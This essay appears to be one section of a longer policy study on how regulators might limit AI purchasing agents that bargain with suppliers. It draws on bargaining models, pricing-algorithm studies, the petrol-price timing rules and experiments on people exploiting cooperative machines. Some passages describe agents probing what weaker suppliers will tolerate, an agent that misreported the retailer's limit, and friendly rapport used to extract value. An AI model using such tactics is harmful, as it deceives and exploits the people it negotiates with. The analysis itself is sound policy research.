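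Still, a cap on how often the agent updates has a weakness in the model, because it makes the agent steadier when the agent is already the steadier side. The agent's record keeps growing between updates, so it becomes even less responsive to an unusual demand from a supplier.

### Steadying the suppliers instead

If steadiness raises a bargainer's share, a regulator could help suppliers become steadier by publishing the terms of past deals, so that each supplier sees more of the market. Under Young's formula, suppliers facing an agent that samples 60 deals get 25% if they sample 20 deals, 40% if they sample 40, and 50% if they sample 60.

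*Communication Networks in Markets* (Gallo, 2020) offers some support from a model in which people hear about deals from those they know. Groups get better terms when their members have many contacts and the contacts are evenly spread. As in Young's model, the least connected people determine everyone's outcome. Gallo's laboratory tests with groups of six supported the predictions. An earlier version, Gallo (2011), also found that price differences between Asian and white buyers in New York's wholesale fish market were consistent with the model.

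The least informed supplier must receive and use the information, so a website that only large suppliers read would achieve little. A trade association could send every member a short price report before each negotiation, or suppliers' software could check the record automatically. The regulator should start the record with the retailer's contracts, since the agent already has that data. If the record also included thousands of deals made by other buyers, the agent might gain as much new information as the suppliers.

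People can also learn from a record to accept too little. If most past contracts gave suppliers 40, a newcomer who reads them will ask for 40, and a longer memory will make that habit harder to break. Publishing deals is therefore safest before an unequal convention has formed. After that, the record would need to show the estimated surplus with each price so suppliers could see what an equal split would have paid.

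Shared records might also help against a more calculating agent. *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model* (Saez-Marti and Weibull, 1998) adds bargainers who predict how an ordinary person would respond to the record of past deals, then make their best reply to that response. This gives them an advantage in some cases, but if everyone is equally well informed about past deals, the long-run result is still the ordinary Nash solution, an equal split when both sides value money in the same way.

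Matros's *Clever agents in adaptive learning* extends the analysis to other two-player games. The number of clever bargainers can affect how often each surviving outcome occurs, but it doesn't change which outcomes survive in the long run, provided that clever bargainers make up less than the whole population. A market where one clever agent does all the buying might not meet that condition.

Records and caps don't address impatience. Robles (2010), in *Evolution, Bargaining, and Time Preferences*, added impatience to Young's model and found that each side's discount factor, the value today of a unit received next period, acts as a bargaining weight. If a unit next period is worth 0.9 today to the retailer and 0.6 to a supplier short of cash, and their memories are equal, the retailer gets 60%. Faster payment would help that supplier more than a slower agent would.

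### What a cap can limit

A designer who still wants a cap has to choose what it applies to.

| Limit on | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Update frequency | The agent may change its demand once a year | It can still make one large jump |
| Step size | The agent may raise its demand by 1 unit at a time | Small increases meet little resistance |
| Memory | The agent may use only its last 20 deals | It may forget useful facts about costs |
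| Model releases | The retailer may replace the model once a year | New data or instructions can change the demand |

Limiting the agent's memory has the opposite effect from the other limits. An agent that uses fewer deals reacts more readily to each one, so by Young's formula it should get a smaller share. Cutting the agent's memory from 60 deals to 20 would have the same effect on the split as raising the suppliers' memory from 20 to 60. Publishing deals is probably the better choice, because it gives the suppliers more information without taking any from the agent.

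Limiting the step size may make an increase easier to impose. If some buyers start asking for 60 instead of 50, a supplier gains by dropping from 50 to 40 only when more than 20% of buyers ask for 60. If they ask for 51, the supplier gains by dropping to 49 once more than 2% do. Ten increases of 1 could therefore succeed even if a single increase of 10 would have failed, so a limit on step size needs a limit on the total increase as well.

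A limit on model releases is the easiest to evade, because an agent can treat each person differently without changing its strategy. Dawid and Dermietzel (2004), in *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?*, simulated 100 bargainers who copied successful strategies. When each strategy was a fixed demand, the population quickly settled on an equal split. When the researchers added a strategy that recognizes the other side's demand and takes whatever is left, the population kept leaving the equal split for long periods. Judging by the payoffs, this may be because someone who insists on 80 gets 80 from a bargainer who adapts.

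The retailer's agent could use such a strategy without anyone changing its code. It would give way to a stubborn manufacturer and take 60 or 70 from a supplier who asks for less. To prevent this, the cap has to cover the demands the agent makes of suppliers as well as the software that produces them, and an inspector has to be able to verify it.

### Stopping an agent from experimenting on suppliers

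The best argument for a cap is that it can discourage an agent from testing what slower learners will tolerate. Suppose a retailer's agent demands 50 everywhere and suppliers ask for 50. It could demand 60 in one town for a week and go back to 50 if the suppliers refused. A failed test would cost the retailer 50 units per contract for a week, while a successful one would bring in 10 more units per contract for the whole year. With a steady flow of contracts, the test is worthwhile if it has more than about a 9% chance of success. If a cap made the agent keep its new demand for a year, that chance would have to be above 83%.

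Unfortunately, the same restriction gives the retailer the kind of commitment Schelling described. It could raise its demand to 60 on January 1 and truthfully tell suppliers that the law forbids it to lower it until the following year. Suppliers who believed this would have to give way or lose the contract, and the retailer might easily reach the 83%.

The cap should therefore restrict increases but let the agent lower its demand at any time. The agent then loses little from a failed test again, but it gets one test a year instead of 52. Each increase should also apply to all suppliers at once, because otherwise the agent could spread its tests across towns and learn just as much.

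None of this helps if the agent starts by demanding 60. It then has no need to raise its demand, and suppliers who face the same high demand all year will learn to ask for 40. A cap needs a fair starting demand, so the regulator has to estimate the surplus after all, though perhaps only once for each type of contract. It would be easier to start from the terms human buyers offered before the retailer introduced the agent. Those terms may also have been unfair, but the agent would at least not make them worse in its first year.

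| What the regulator finds | Would a cap help? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent starts near an equal split and raises its demand when some suppliers accept less | Yes | Limit increases and allow reductions at any time |
| The agent tests higher demands on small groups of suppliers | Yes | Allow one increase a year, for all suppliers at once |
| The agent holds at 60 while suppliers come down to 40 | No, it would protect the unequal convention | Reset the demand to 50 before considering a cap |
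| No convention has formed, and the likely unequal outcomes are close to 60–40 | Probably not, because a fast agent tends to give way | Leave its speed alone, or fix the split |
| No convention has formed, and the unequal outcomes are close to 80–20 | Perhaps a little, unless suppliers are cautious | Try a cap in a few regions first |
| The agent draws on many more past deals than suppliers do | No, it would make the agent steadier | Give every supplier the terms of past deals |
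| Suppliers can't afford to wait | No | Require faster payment |

More than one row can apply at once. For example, an agent that already gets 60 from most suppliers might also be testing demands of 70 on a few. The regulator should then reset the demand to 50 before capping increases, because a cap imposed first would stop the tests but leave suppliers with 40.

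## What limits on repricing speed have done in existing markets

None of the experiments described so far put a revision cap on a bargaining agent. The nearest evidence comes from sellers who post prices. Online shops reprice at very different speeds, and several governments limit how often petrol stations can raise prices.

### How one fast seller can raise everyone's prices

Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, recorded the hourly prices of seven brands of allergy medicine at five large American online retailers for a year and a half. Two of the retailers could change a price within the hour, one repriced once a day, and two repriced only early on Sundays. After one of the weekly retailers changed a price, the two fastest changed their own prices for the same product 13% and 34% more often than usual over the next three days. The fastest retailer was the cheapest.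 For identical products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest, and the weekly retailers about 30% more.

Brown and MacKay argue that fast repricing can raise prices at every retailer. Suppose two shops sell the same medicine, which costs them nothing to supply. Each sells 28 packs, minus 3 for every dollar of its own price, plus 2 for every dollar of its rival's price. If they set their prices at the same moment, each charges $7 and earns $147.

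Now suppose one shop has to fix its price for the week and the other can respond at once. The slow shop does best to charge $8, and the fast shop responds with $7.33. The slow shop would earn slightly more by cutting its price to $7 if its rival stayed at $7.33. But the fast shop would follow it down to $7 within the hour, so the slow shop keeps its price at $8. It earns $149, the fast shop earns $161, and customers pay more at both. The fast shop's speed works as a commitment, because its rival knows it will respond to any price cut.

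Brown and MacKay fitted a model of this kind to the five retailers. Simulated average prices were 5% higher than if all five had set their prices simultaneously. Profits were 22% higher for the fastest retailer and about 4% higher for the weekly retailers. The simulation assumes equal costs and uses Google searches to approximate market shares. The observed price gaps could have other causes, although Brown and MacKay found little evidence that shipping costs explained them.

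In the demand game, the slower side can gain at the faster side's expense, but here the slow and fast sellers both gain and their customers pay higher prices. The same could happen among buyers. If the retailer's agent can match any better offer a rival buyer makes to a supplier, the rival has less reason to make one, and suppliers get less from both. A regulator who looked only at how the agent bargains with each supplier would miss this.

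### Slowing one firm or the whole market

Brown and MacKay mention in a footnote that regulators could limit how often firms update their prices and algorithms, which might restore simultaneous pricing. In a letter to Britain's competition authority, they suggested putting all firms on the same schedule, such as one price change a day, and called for more research on the costs. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022), which MacKay co-wrote, favors a common schedule for most markets where algorithms set prices. An inspector would only have to check when prices changed, whereas enforcing a ban on using rivals' prices would mean examining every algorithm. But firms would respond more slowly to changes in the market and might find it easier to collude.

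These proposals slow the whole market, whereas slowing a single firm could raise prices by making pricing speeds unequal. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) cites a study by Byrne and colleagues of a petrol retailer that, after a legal settlement, could no longer quickly observe and respond to its rivals' prices. The study found that unequal pricing speeds increased prices. A cap on only the largest retailer's agent might therefore weaken competition for suppliers, though the comparison is imperfect because petrol stations see one another's prices and buyers usually don't.

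The 2025 paper raises a more serious problem for revision caps. An algorithm's speed can mean how fast it reacts under its current rule or how often its owner changes that rule. In Brown and MacKay's model, the firm with the most power over its rival reacts quickly but rarely changes its rule.

In the two-shop example, suppose the fast shop's rule is to match the slow shop's price immediately. The slow shop then sells 28 packs minus one for every dollar of the shared price, so it does best to charge $14, twice the original price. Each shop earns $196. But once the slow shop charges $14, the fast shop could earn $261 by dropping its rule and charging $9.33. A slow shop that expected this wouldn't charge $14. If the law stopped the fast shop from changing its rule for a year, the slow shop could rely on the matching, and both prices would stay at $14.

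A revision cap could therefore strengthen an agent by making its threats and promises more believable. In Brown and MacKay's main version, the punishment is undercutting instead of matching, and customers can end up worse off than if the two firms had colluded.

The rival can learn to charge more without knowing that an algorithm is responding to it. In another version, it sees only its own prices and profits, and keeps adjusting its price in whichever direction raises its profit. Each time it tries a lower price, the fast firm lowers its price too, so the cut attracts few customers.

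Small suppliers also learn mostly from their own contracts. If the retailer's agent cut its order whenever a supplier asked for more, suppliers would learn to ask for less, even if a cap kept the agent's rule unchanged.

### What petrol-price rules changed

Petrol stations in many cities raise their prices sharply and then undercut one another until the next increase. Three governments have limited these price changes in different ways.

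| Place | Price increases | Price reductions | Prices drivers can look up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia | Once a day, at 6 a.m. | Once a day, at 6 a.m. | Every station's price for the next day |
| Austria | Once a day, at noon | At any time | Only those of the cheaper half of stations |
| Germany, since April 2026 | Once a day, at noon | At any time | Every station's current price |

Western Australia's rule is the closest to the common schedule that MacKay and Brown suggest. According to Consumer Protection WA's *FuelWatch and fuel prices*, stations must report the next day's price by 2 p.m. and keep to it for 24 hours. Supporters of the rule told an inquiry by the Parliament of Australia (2008) that it makes leading a price increase riskier, because a station that raises its price has to remain the most expensive in the area for a whole day, when otherwise it could expect others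 to follow within hours.

Opponents claimed that the rule had raised prices instead. The national competition authority tested this claim statistically, but its analysis led to an inconclusive dispute, according to the Parliament of Australia's *FuelWatch in Western Australia* (2008). One difficulty was that tax changes around 2000 might have affected stations' margins differently in western and eastern Australia, which made the eastern states an uncertain comparison.

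The Austrian evidence is also mixed. *Price Effects of the Austrian Fuel Price Fixing Act*, by Becker, Pfeifer and Schweikert, compares Austrian prices with a synthetic control, an estimate of how they would have moved without the rule. Immediately after the rule began, petrol was 23.4% cheaper than this estimate and diesel 6.6% cheaper. That is a surprisingly large effect for a rule about the timing of increases, and later researchers cite the published version of the study as showing no clear effect on average prices.

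Fasoula and Schweikert (2020) studied how closely Austrian pump prices followed stations' costs in *Price Regulations and Price Adjustment Dynamics*. They found that petrol prices responded faster to costs after the rule, but did not find the same for diesel. Austria's government is satisfied with the rule and has extended it to the end of 2028, according to VOL.AT's *Austria Extends Fuel Price Regulation Until 2028*. The minister responsible partly credits the rule for fuel prices below the eurozone average, but that comparison can't separate the rule's effect from those of taxes and other differences between countries.

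Germany copied the noon rule after the war in Iran pushed up fuel prices. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026) examined about 15,000 stations in the two weeks before and after the rule took effect on April 1. It tested whether stations' margins, meaning the pump price minus taxes and the wholesale price, jumped when the rule began. Petrol margins rose by about 6 cents a litre, or €3 on a 50-litre tank. Diesel margins showed no clear change, but they had swung so widely before the rule that a small effect would have been hard to detect.

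Every German station came under the rule on the same day, so Jung and colleagues had no unaffected stations for comparison. The period also included Easter and the continuing energy crisis. The researchers controlled for holidays and wholesale costs, and they call their results preliminary. Still, later reports don't point to cheaper fuel. Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel* reports that the government's first assessment was that prices had probably not fallen.

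Stations changed prices less often under the rule. The price of petrol had previously changed up to 22 times a day on average, according to the Bundesregierung's *Fuel tax and petrol station regulations*, and the government put the new figure at six or seven. But the single increase was large. Heise online's *ADAC* reports that the motoring club ADAC found petrol rose by about 9 cents at noon in the first weeks. ADAC said oil companies added a surcharge at noon to cover the risk of rising costs and then removed it only slowly. Newswav's *Germany sees record swings in fuel prices under new rules* reports that the gap between the highest and lowest petrol price on an average day reached a record 14.6 cents a litre.

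Drivers who could fill up in the morning gained from a more predictable period of low prices, while those who needed fuel just after noon paid the most. The hour at which stations may raise prices therefore matters. Siemroth (2026), in *The Optimal Reset-Hour of a Once-Daily Petrol Price Increase Limit*, found that before the rule, German weekday prices peaked at 7 a.m. and were lowest at 7 p.m. Under the rule, they are lowest from about 7 a.m. until noon, which does little to help drivers who fill up on the way home.

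Small and independent stations increased their petrol margins most, by about 0.8 cents a litre more than the large chains. Yet dpa-AFX's *Freie Tankstellen fordern Ende der 12-Uhr-Regel* (2026) reports that about two thirds of the independent stations in a trade association's survey wanted the rule abolished. Both findings can be true, because a higher margin on each litre doesn't help a station that sells fewer litres, and Jung and colleagues measured only the first two weeks. By September, the state of Schleswig-Holstein had brought the rule before the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's states (dpa-AFX, *ROUNDUP*, 2026).

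Brown and MacKay's theory suggests one reason why a noon rule might fail to lower prices. A German station can still respond immediately to a rival's price cut, so the threat of a response discourages cuts as much as before. Raising prices at noon is also fairly safe, because a station can lower them again within minutes if its rivals don't follow. In Western Australia, it would have to wait until 6 the next morning. The Australian rule is therefore the better design in theory, but the dispute over its effects is unresolved, so it is unclear whether it has worked better in practice.

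### What changes when the terms are private

The cap suggested earlier for the retailer's agent limits increases but allows reductions at any time, as the German rule does, so it could lead to the same behavior. Suppose the agent is asking for 50 of the 100 units and may raise its demand only on January 1. The retailer thinks suppliers might become more willing to accept 40 later in the year. Without a cap, the agent could wait to find out, but the cap gives it a reason to ask for 60 in January and come down if suppliers refuse.

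The suppliers would be in a worse position than German drivers. When a petrol station lowers its price in the afternoon, everyone who stops there pays less, including people who never compare prices. But the retailer's agent could return to 50 for the few suppliers who refused 60 and keep demanding 60 from everyone else. The suppliers who most need protection would probably not refuse.

A regulator could require any reduction to apply to all similar suppliers, but that would make the agent less willing to concede. Suppose it buys from 100 suppliers and one of them holds out for 50. Conceding to that supplier alone gains the agent 50 units. If it has to concede to all of them, it still gains those 50 but loses 10 on each of the other 99 contracts, a total of 990, so it will lose the supplier instead. It would concede only if at least 17 of the 100 refused. The rule would give the retailer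 the same argument that the union has in Schelling's essay. Limiting the size of the January increase is safer, because it restricts what the agent can take from suppliers who don't resist without penalizing those who do.

Private terms also remove much of the benefit of a fixed price. Drivers benefit because they can compare the price with the one at the next station, and in Western Australia they can do so the day before. A supplier who can't see other buyers' offers or other suppliers' contracts learns little from knowing that the agent's demand hasn't changed since January. Publishing deals, as suggested earlier, would help only if suppliers could compare contracts for different goods and quantities.

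Violations by purchasing agents would also be harder to catch. Between April 1 and May 11, 2,995 of 15,240 German stations raised their prices outside the permitted time, about 17,000 times in total, according to Newswav's *Nearly one in five German petrol stations breached new pricing rule*. Still, if all the stations opened daily, they averaged fewer than three such increases each per 100 days. A fuel-price service could count the violations because German stations already report their price changes to a public database. A purchasing agent leaves no such public record, and if it asks one supplier for 50 and the next for 60, it can attribute the difference to delivery dates or quality.

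Finally, drivers don't make demands. They can buy somewhere else or at another time, but they don't learn to ask for 40 because they expect the station to insist on 60. The petrol studies can show how firms respond to a limit on their prices, but not whether slowing an agent would change what suppliers learn to ask for, which is the effect the Red King models predict.

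## Making agents accommodating, and how people respond

A revision cap slows the agent down, but it can still ask for 60. An accommodating agent asks for less or gives way sooner. Whether this works depends on how people respond. In experiments with games, bargaining and driving, many people used a machine's generosity to get still more.

### Opening lower and conceding faster

The simplest ways to make an agent accommodating are to lower its opening demand or have it concede faster. Suppose the retailer's agent and a supplier each open by demanding 80 of the 100 units, then give up 5 units a round. Their demands exceed the surplus by 60 and the gap closes by 10 a round, so they settle at 50 each after six rounds. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time.

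| Agent | Supplier | Rounds | Agent gets | Supplier gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens at 80, concedes 5 a round | Opens at 80, concedes 5 a round | 6 | 50 | 50 |
| Opens at 70, concedes 5 a round | Opens at 80, concedes 5 a round | 5 | 45 | 55 |
| Opens at 80, concedes 10 a round | Opens at 80, concedes 5 a round | 4 | 40 | 60 |
| Opens at 80, concedes 10 a round | Opens at 80, concedes 2 a round | 5 | 30 | 70 |

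In the last row, the supplier has noticed that the agent concedes quickly and has slowed its own concessions. The designer can prevent this by setting a minimum share for the agent, perhaps 40.

An agent can be friendly without making concessions. In the negotiation competition that Vaccaro and Curhan describe, an agent called Therapist 2.0 was instructed to build rapport above all. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), it was also instructed to use what it learned to get "every drop of value you can out of this deal", and it did well at claiming value for itself. To judge whether an agent is accommodating, a regulator should look at the contracts, because the transcripts could be misleading.

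### Giving weight to the supplier's gain

A more general method is to change the agent's goal from maximizing the retailer's gain, R, to maximizing R + wS, where S is the supplier's gain and w is a weight. When w is 0, the supplier's gain doesn't count, and when w is 1, it counts as much as the retailer's.

Suppose the agent makes a single offer and knows from experience how many suppliers accept each amount. The last column shows its score with a weight of 0.4.

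| Offer to supplier | Suppliers who accept | Retailer's average gain | Suppliers' average gain | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 | 70.0 |
| 40 | 90% | 54 | 36 | 68.4 |
| 30 | 70% | 49 | 21 | 57.4 |

An agent that gives the supplier no weight would offer 40, because that earns the retailer 54 on average. The weighted agent offers 50, which costs the retailer 4 units per contract and earns suppliers 14 more, because ten more deals in every hundred go through. Any weight above about 0.29 changes the offer.

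The method has a serious gap, though, because an agent with a weight below 1 gives nothing extra to a supplier who is certain to accept a low offer, such as the workshop that has wages to pay on Friday. The weighted agent offered more than 40 only because some suppliers would have refused 40. If a supplier is certain to accept 40, that offer scores 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 76, while an equal split scores only 70. Each additional unit given to the supplier subtracts 1 from the score and adds back only 0.4, so the agent offers more only if that makes a refusal less likely.

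The same agent is far too generous to a manufacturer who refuses to compromise. If the manufacturer insists on 160 units, more than the whole surplus, the retailer loses 60 by agreeing. But the manufacturer's gain adds 64 to the agent's score, for a net score of 4. No deal would score zero, so the agent agrees.

The designer can close both gaps with limits. The agent could always offer at least 50 and never accept a demand above 60, so that the weight determines only what happens in between. With these limits, the agent is close to a fixed-split agent with some room for disagreement, and it needs the same estimate of the surplus as a fixed-split agent does.

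### Who pays for the concession

The agent's principal bears the loss from any concession, minus the value of any deals the concession saves. At 4 units per contract, the retailer in the example loses 4,000 units over a thousand contracts, which it can probably afford.

Some principals can't afford to have their agents concede to humans. Suppose a small workshop uses an agent to buy steel from a manufacturer whose sales director is human. An agent designed to concede to humans would transfer 10 units from the workshop to the manufacturer. The same rule would make a tenant's agent concede to a landlord who negotiates in person. The rule protects the weaker side only when that side has no agent. A better rule would depend on the parties' fallbacks and let a principal who is a private individual decide whether to be generous.

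AI developers have so far asked for less than this. In the constitution it published in January 2026 to set out how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic tells Claude not to harm or deceive third parties on a principal's behalf, and to treat people it doesn't represent with decency and care. An agent that followed these instructions wouldn't misreport the retailer's limit, as the agent in the earlier example did, but it could still honestly hold out for 60.

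Suppliers can also keep expecting a concession after the retailer withdraws it. If the agent always settles for 40, suppliers learn to ask for 60, and if the retailer later returns to demanding 50, deals fail until suppliers learn to ask for less. A supplier who remembers ten deals, all with this retailer, will keep asking for 60 until two have failed, because nine successes in ten still bring in 54 on average, more than the 50 from an even split. Each supplier could therefore lose two contracts when the concession ends, so it is safer for the retailer to start with one it can maintain.

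### How readily people take advantage of machines

The "machine penalty" is researchers' term for people's lower willingness to cooperate with artificial partners than with humans. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that studies repeatedly find this penalty, and also find that people are more willing to exploit machines and feel less guilty about doing so.

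The best-known evidence comes from *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021), which reports nine experiments with nearly 2,000 people. One used the Trust game. The first player can end the game at once, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player choose between 70 points each and 100 for themselves with nothing for the first player. The researchers told people whether their partner was a human or an AI. The AI copied the choices people had made when playing each other, so it was as cooperative as a person.

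| Game | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity game, last move | 43% | 22% |

Distrust doesn't explain the gap, since 83% of second players in the Trust game had predicted that the AI would cooperate, compared with 79% for a human partner. People weren't simply trying to beat the machine either. In the stag hunt, a player who betrays a cooperative partner ends up ahead of the partner but earns less than by cooperating, and the gap in that game was small enough to be chance. Whether people cooperated with machines or took advantage of them depended on which earned them more.

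The Reciprocity game tested most directly how people respond to an accommodating agent. The second player could keep a safe sum or risk it purely to help the first player, who then chose whether to share the result or keep it all. Only 22% of people shared with an AI that had taken this risk, and those who kept everything felt much less guilty than those who did the same to a person.

People may exploit a retailer's AI agent even when it plainly works for somebody. In four follow-up experiments, Karpus and colleagues told half of the participants that the AI earned money for the institution it represented. People still exploited it in the Trust game. In Chicken they cooperated more than before, which the researchers attributed partly to greater caution during the pandemic.

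The Trust game resembles a problem in purchasing. The agent might pay a supplier a good price all year in the hope that the supplier will reserve stock for it during a shortage, but the supplier can then sell that stock to someone else. The players in these games, however, played each other once, for at most a couple of dollars, and had no reputation to protect. A supplier who wants next year's contract has more reason to reserve the stock.

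A well-meant concession could still become expensive if people exploit it. Suppose the agent pays 60 instead of 50 to any supplier who reports being in financial difficulty, and 20 out of 100 suppliers really are. If everyone is honest, the policy costs the retailer 200 units. If the other 80 lied as often as second players chose the selfish option against a human, there would be 40 claims, costing 400 units. If they lied as often as second players chose that option against an AI, there would be about 73 claims, costing 730 units. Lying to a buyer differs from keeping money in a game, so the true figures could be quite different, but the policy would need some check on who is in difficulty.

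The tendency also varies between countries. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated the Trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the earlier American participants. In the Trust game, 66% of second players in Japan cooperated with a human and 56% with an AI. In the prisoner's dilemma, 41% cooperated with a human and 42% with an AI. On a scale from 0 to 6, people in Japan who exploited a cooperative AI rated their guilt at 2.5, while Americans who did so rated theirs at 0.7.

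The paper's claim that people in Japan don't exploit machines is a little too strong. The ten-point gap in the Trust game could be chance, but so few people took part that the study could easily have missed a real gap of that size. The difference between the countries is the firmer result, and it remained when the researchers controlled for age, gender and other characteristics. A retailer that buys in both countries can't assume that a given level of generosity will cost the same in each.

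### What people offer a machine when they bargain with it

The games in those experiments offer only two choices, so they may exaggerate how differently people treat machines in an ordinary negotiation. Fu and colleagues had 78 people in Osaka bargain over 100 points for ten rounds, with either another person or GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI. One side made an offer, and the other could accept it or make a counteroffer. If the first side refused the counteroffer, it made a final offer. Each refusal cut the points to 60% of their previous value for the first side and 40% for the second.

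People opened by offering 41.7 points on average to another person and 38.2 to the model. Out of 130 opening offers to each, they proposed an equal split 27 times to people and 9 times to the model. The machine penalty appeared here too, but at 3.5 points in 100 it was much smaller than in the Trust game. One reason may be that a bargainer who offers too little risks a refusal, while the second player in the Trust game risks nothing.

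The model's own behavior shows how a generous counteroffer could reward a low opening offer. Nobody told the model to be accommodating, and when it opened, it nearly always offered 40. But when it refused a person's opening offer, it proposed to give that person 58 points on average. The delay cut each point's value to 60%, so someone who had offered the model 35 and hoped to keep 65 would now get the equivalent of about 35. Had points kept their full value, that person would have lost only 7, and someone who had offered 45 would have gained 3 from being refused. The retailer's agent shouldn't answer a low offer with a better deal than the supplier could have had by making a fair offer.

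People who bargained with the model were also slightly more likely to report testing how little it would accept, though the difference was only marginally significant. They felt less anger and disappointment than people who bargained with each other.

### Telling people who benefits

Fu and colleagues also tested whether people would treat the model differently if its earnings could go to a person. Their offers to the model, which averaged 38.3, did not clearly change. But people accepted unequal offers from the model 97.6% of the time, compared with 86.0% when its points went to nobody.

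The change mainly benefited the agent's side, because people became more willing to accept less than half. If the retailer's agent told suppliers that a hard-pressed buyer's bonus depended on the deal, they might well accept offers of 40 more often. A rule meant to protect suppliers should require the agent to say truthfully whom it represents and forbid it from using that person's needs as an argument.

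The experiment is also hard to interpret. The researchers told participants only that their own payment might depend on an AI agent's earnings, but did not say explicitly that another participant might receive the points. Some people may have accepted low offers because they thought they might receive the agent's points themselves. Each condition had only 26 people, so a few cautious or confused participants could account for much of the difference.

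Still, other research suggests that people consider who receives a machine's earnings. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project* describes an experiment in which people who weren't told who received the earnings made self-serving assumptions and showed the machine little consideration. But *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) reports research where people were less fair and cooperative even when an AI made decisions on another person's behalf. They behaved normally when they weren't sure whether an AI was involved. Disguising the agent as a person might therefore reduce exploitation, but it would deceive the people the rule is meant to protect. Karpus and colleagues add that people who can't tell which partners are machines might start treating other humans worse.

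### Driverless cars that give way

The longest experience with accommodating machines comes from driving. In 2016, the urban planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball modelled a pedestrian and a car as players in a game of chicken. Pedestrians hesitate to step out in front of a human driver, who may be distracted or drunk, but they can cross whenever they like in front of a driverless car because it will stop. In UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, Millard-Ball compares the passenger's experience to driving down a street "filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children".

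Millard-Ball saw some good in this, because pedestrians would gain and planners could respond by building streets around them. But passengers would have slower journeys and might stop using the cars. The retailer is in the same position as the passengers. Suppliers still benefit from a concession they exploit, so it may partly serve its purpose, but it lasts only as long as the retailer is willing to pay for it.

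Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, made its cars less accommodating. For years they waited at stop signs for everyone else and let other drivers in. By the summer of 2025, they had started to edge forward at crosswalks once a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) quotes Waymo's Chris Ludwick as saying that the company has been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive", which he says was necessary for expanding in a city as busy as San Francisco.

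Ludwick's reason for the change was that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. One example was a car stuck behind a delivery truck because it wouldn't cross a double yellow line the way a human driver would. Another Waymo manager, David Margines, said that an assertive driver is more predictable to other people on the road, according to SFist. Neither of them said that pedestrians or drivers had learned to exploit the cars, so their reasons don't confirm Millard-Ball's prediction, although Bindley's article does compare the cars to a nice guy who is tired of people taking advantage.

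Exploitation and obstruction need different remedies. Someone who cuts in because they know the car will brake gains at the passenger's expense. When a car sits behind a parked truck, nobody gains, and the people queued behind it also lose time. A purchasing agent can also obstruct, by inviting suppliers to reconsider every clause or by waiting politely for a counteroffer that a busy workshop never sends.

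The retailer's records can show which problem it has.

| What the records show | Likely problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers who have dealt with the agent often get 60, and similar newcomers get 50 | Exploitation | Limit the concession or make it conditional |
| Shares stay at 50, but negotiations take three weeks instead of one | Obstruction | Set deadlines and let the agent make firm proposals |
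| Repeat suppliers get more and also take longer | Probably exploitation, if they hold out because waiting pays | Stop improving offers merely because time has passed |

The distinction matters because a firm could cite delays as a reason to make its agent tougher on price. If the delays come from indecision, the firm can make the agent more decisive and still have it offer 50.

The change's effect on people outside the cars is unclear. Waymo reports that its cars have 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, but that figure doesn't compare the cars before and after they became more assertive. Margines said, based on data SFist hadn't seen, that the new behavior had made the cars safer. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarizes a later CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. One pedestrian in Bindley's article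 was startled when a car began to accelerate just after he passed in front of it. People who have learned to rely on an accommodating machine can be caught off guard when it becomes less so, as suppliers would be if the agent suddenly stopped accepting 60.

### Generosity with conditions

A driverless car can be considerate without letting people force it to give way every time. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) tested this in an online game in which a person and a driverless car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. Whoever started closer had the right of way. People earned 13 cents a round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took to cross, so they earned more by forcing the car to back off the bridge.

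The car always gave way to 18 of the participants to avoid a collision. It also gave way to another 37, but punished them in the next round by driving onto the bridge first and blocking it for 18 seconds while sounding its horn. If the person then respected the right of way, the car went back to cooperating.

To choose the punishment, the researchers capped what the person could earn in the punishment round at 2 cents. Of the car's strategies that would enforce this cap even against the person's best response, they picked the one that cost the car least. They ruled out deliberate crashes, and blocking the bridge forever would have kept the car from finishing its own journey. In their simplified version of the game, a person earned about 12 cents by crossing first and 10 by waiting for the car. Bullying therefore gained a person about 2 cents, then lost them 8 to 10 in the punishment round.

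About 15% of people in each group never bullied the car. Retaliation reduced repeat bullying, though one punishment often wasn't enough. All 16 people who bullied the car that always gave way did it again, compared with 17 of the 31 who bullied the car that retaliated. Retaliation also made people more likely to call their own driving fair (73%, compared with 32% of the others). The experiment can't separate the effect of the punishment from that of the horn. In informal tests, people who didn't hear the horn didn't understand why the car was blocking them.

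The retailer's agent could work in a similar way. If a supplier insists on 60, the agent accepts, so nobody loses a contract, but it makes the next order smaller. Suppose an equal split of a full-sized order gives the supplier 50. If the next order is a quarter smaller, an equal split gives the supplier 37.5, for a total of 97.5 over the two contracts. Asking for 50 each time would have earned it 100. Any cut of more than a fifth leaves the supplier worse off for insisting on 60. Suppliers would have to know the rule in advance, for the same reason that the car needed its horn.

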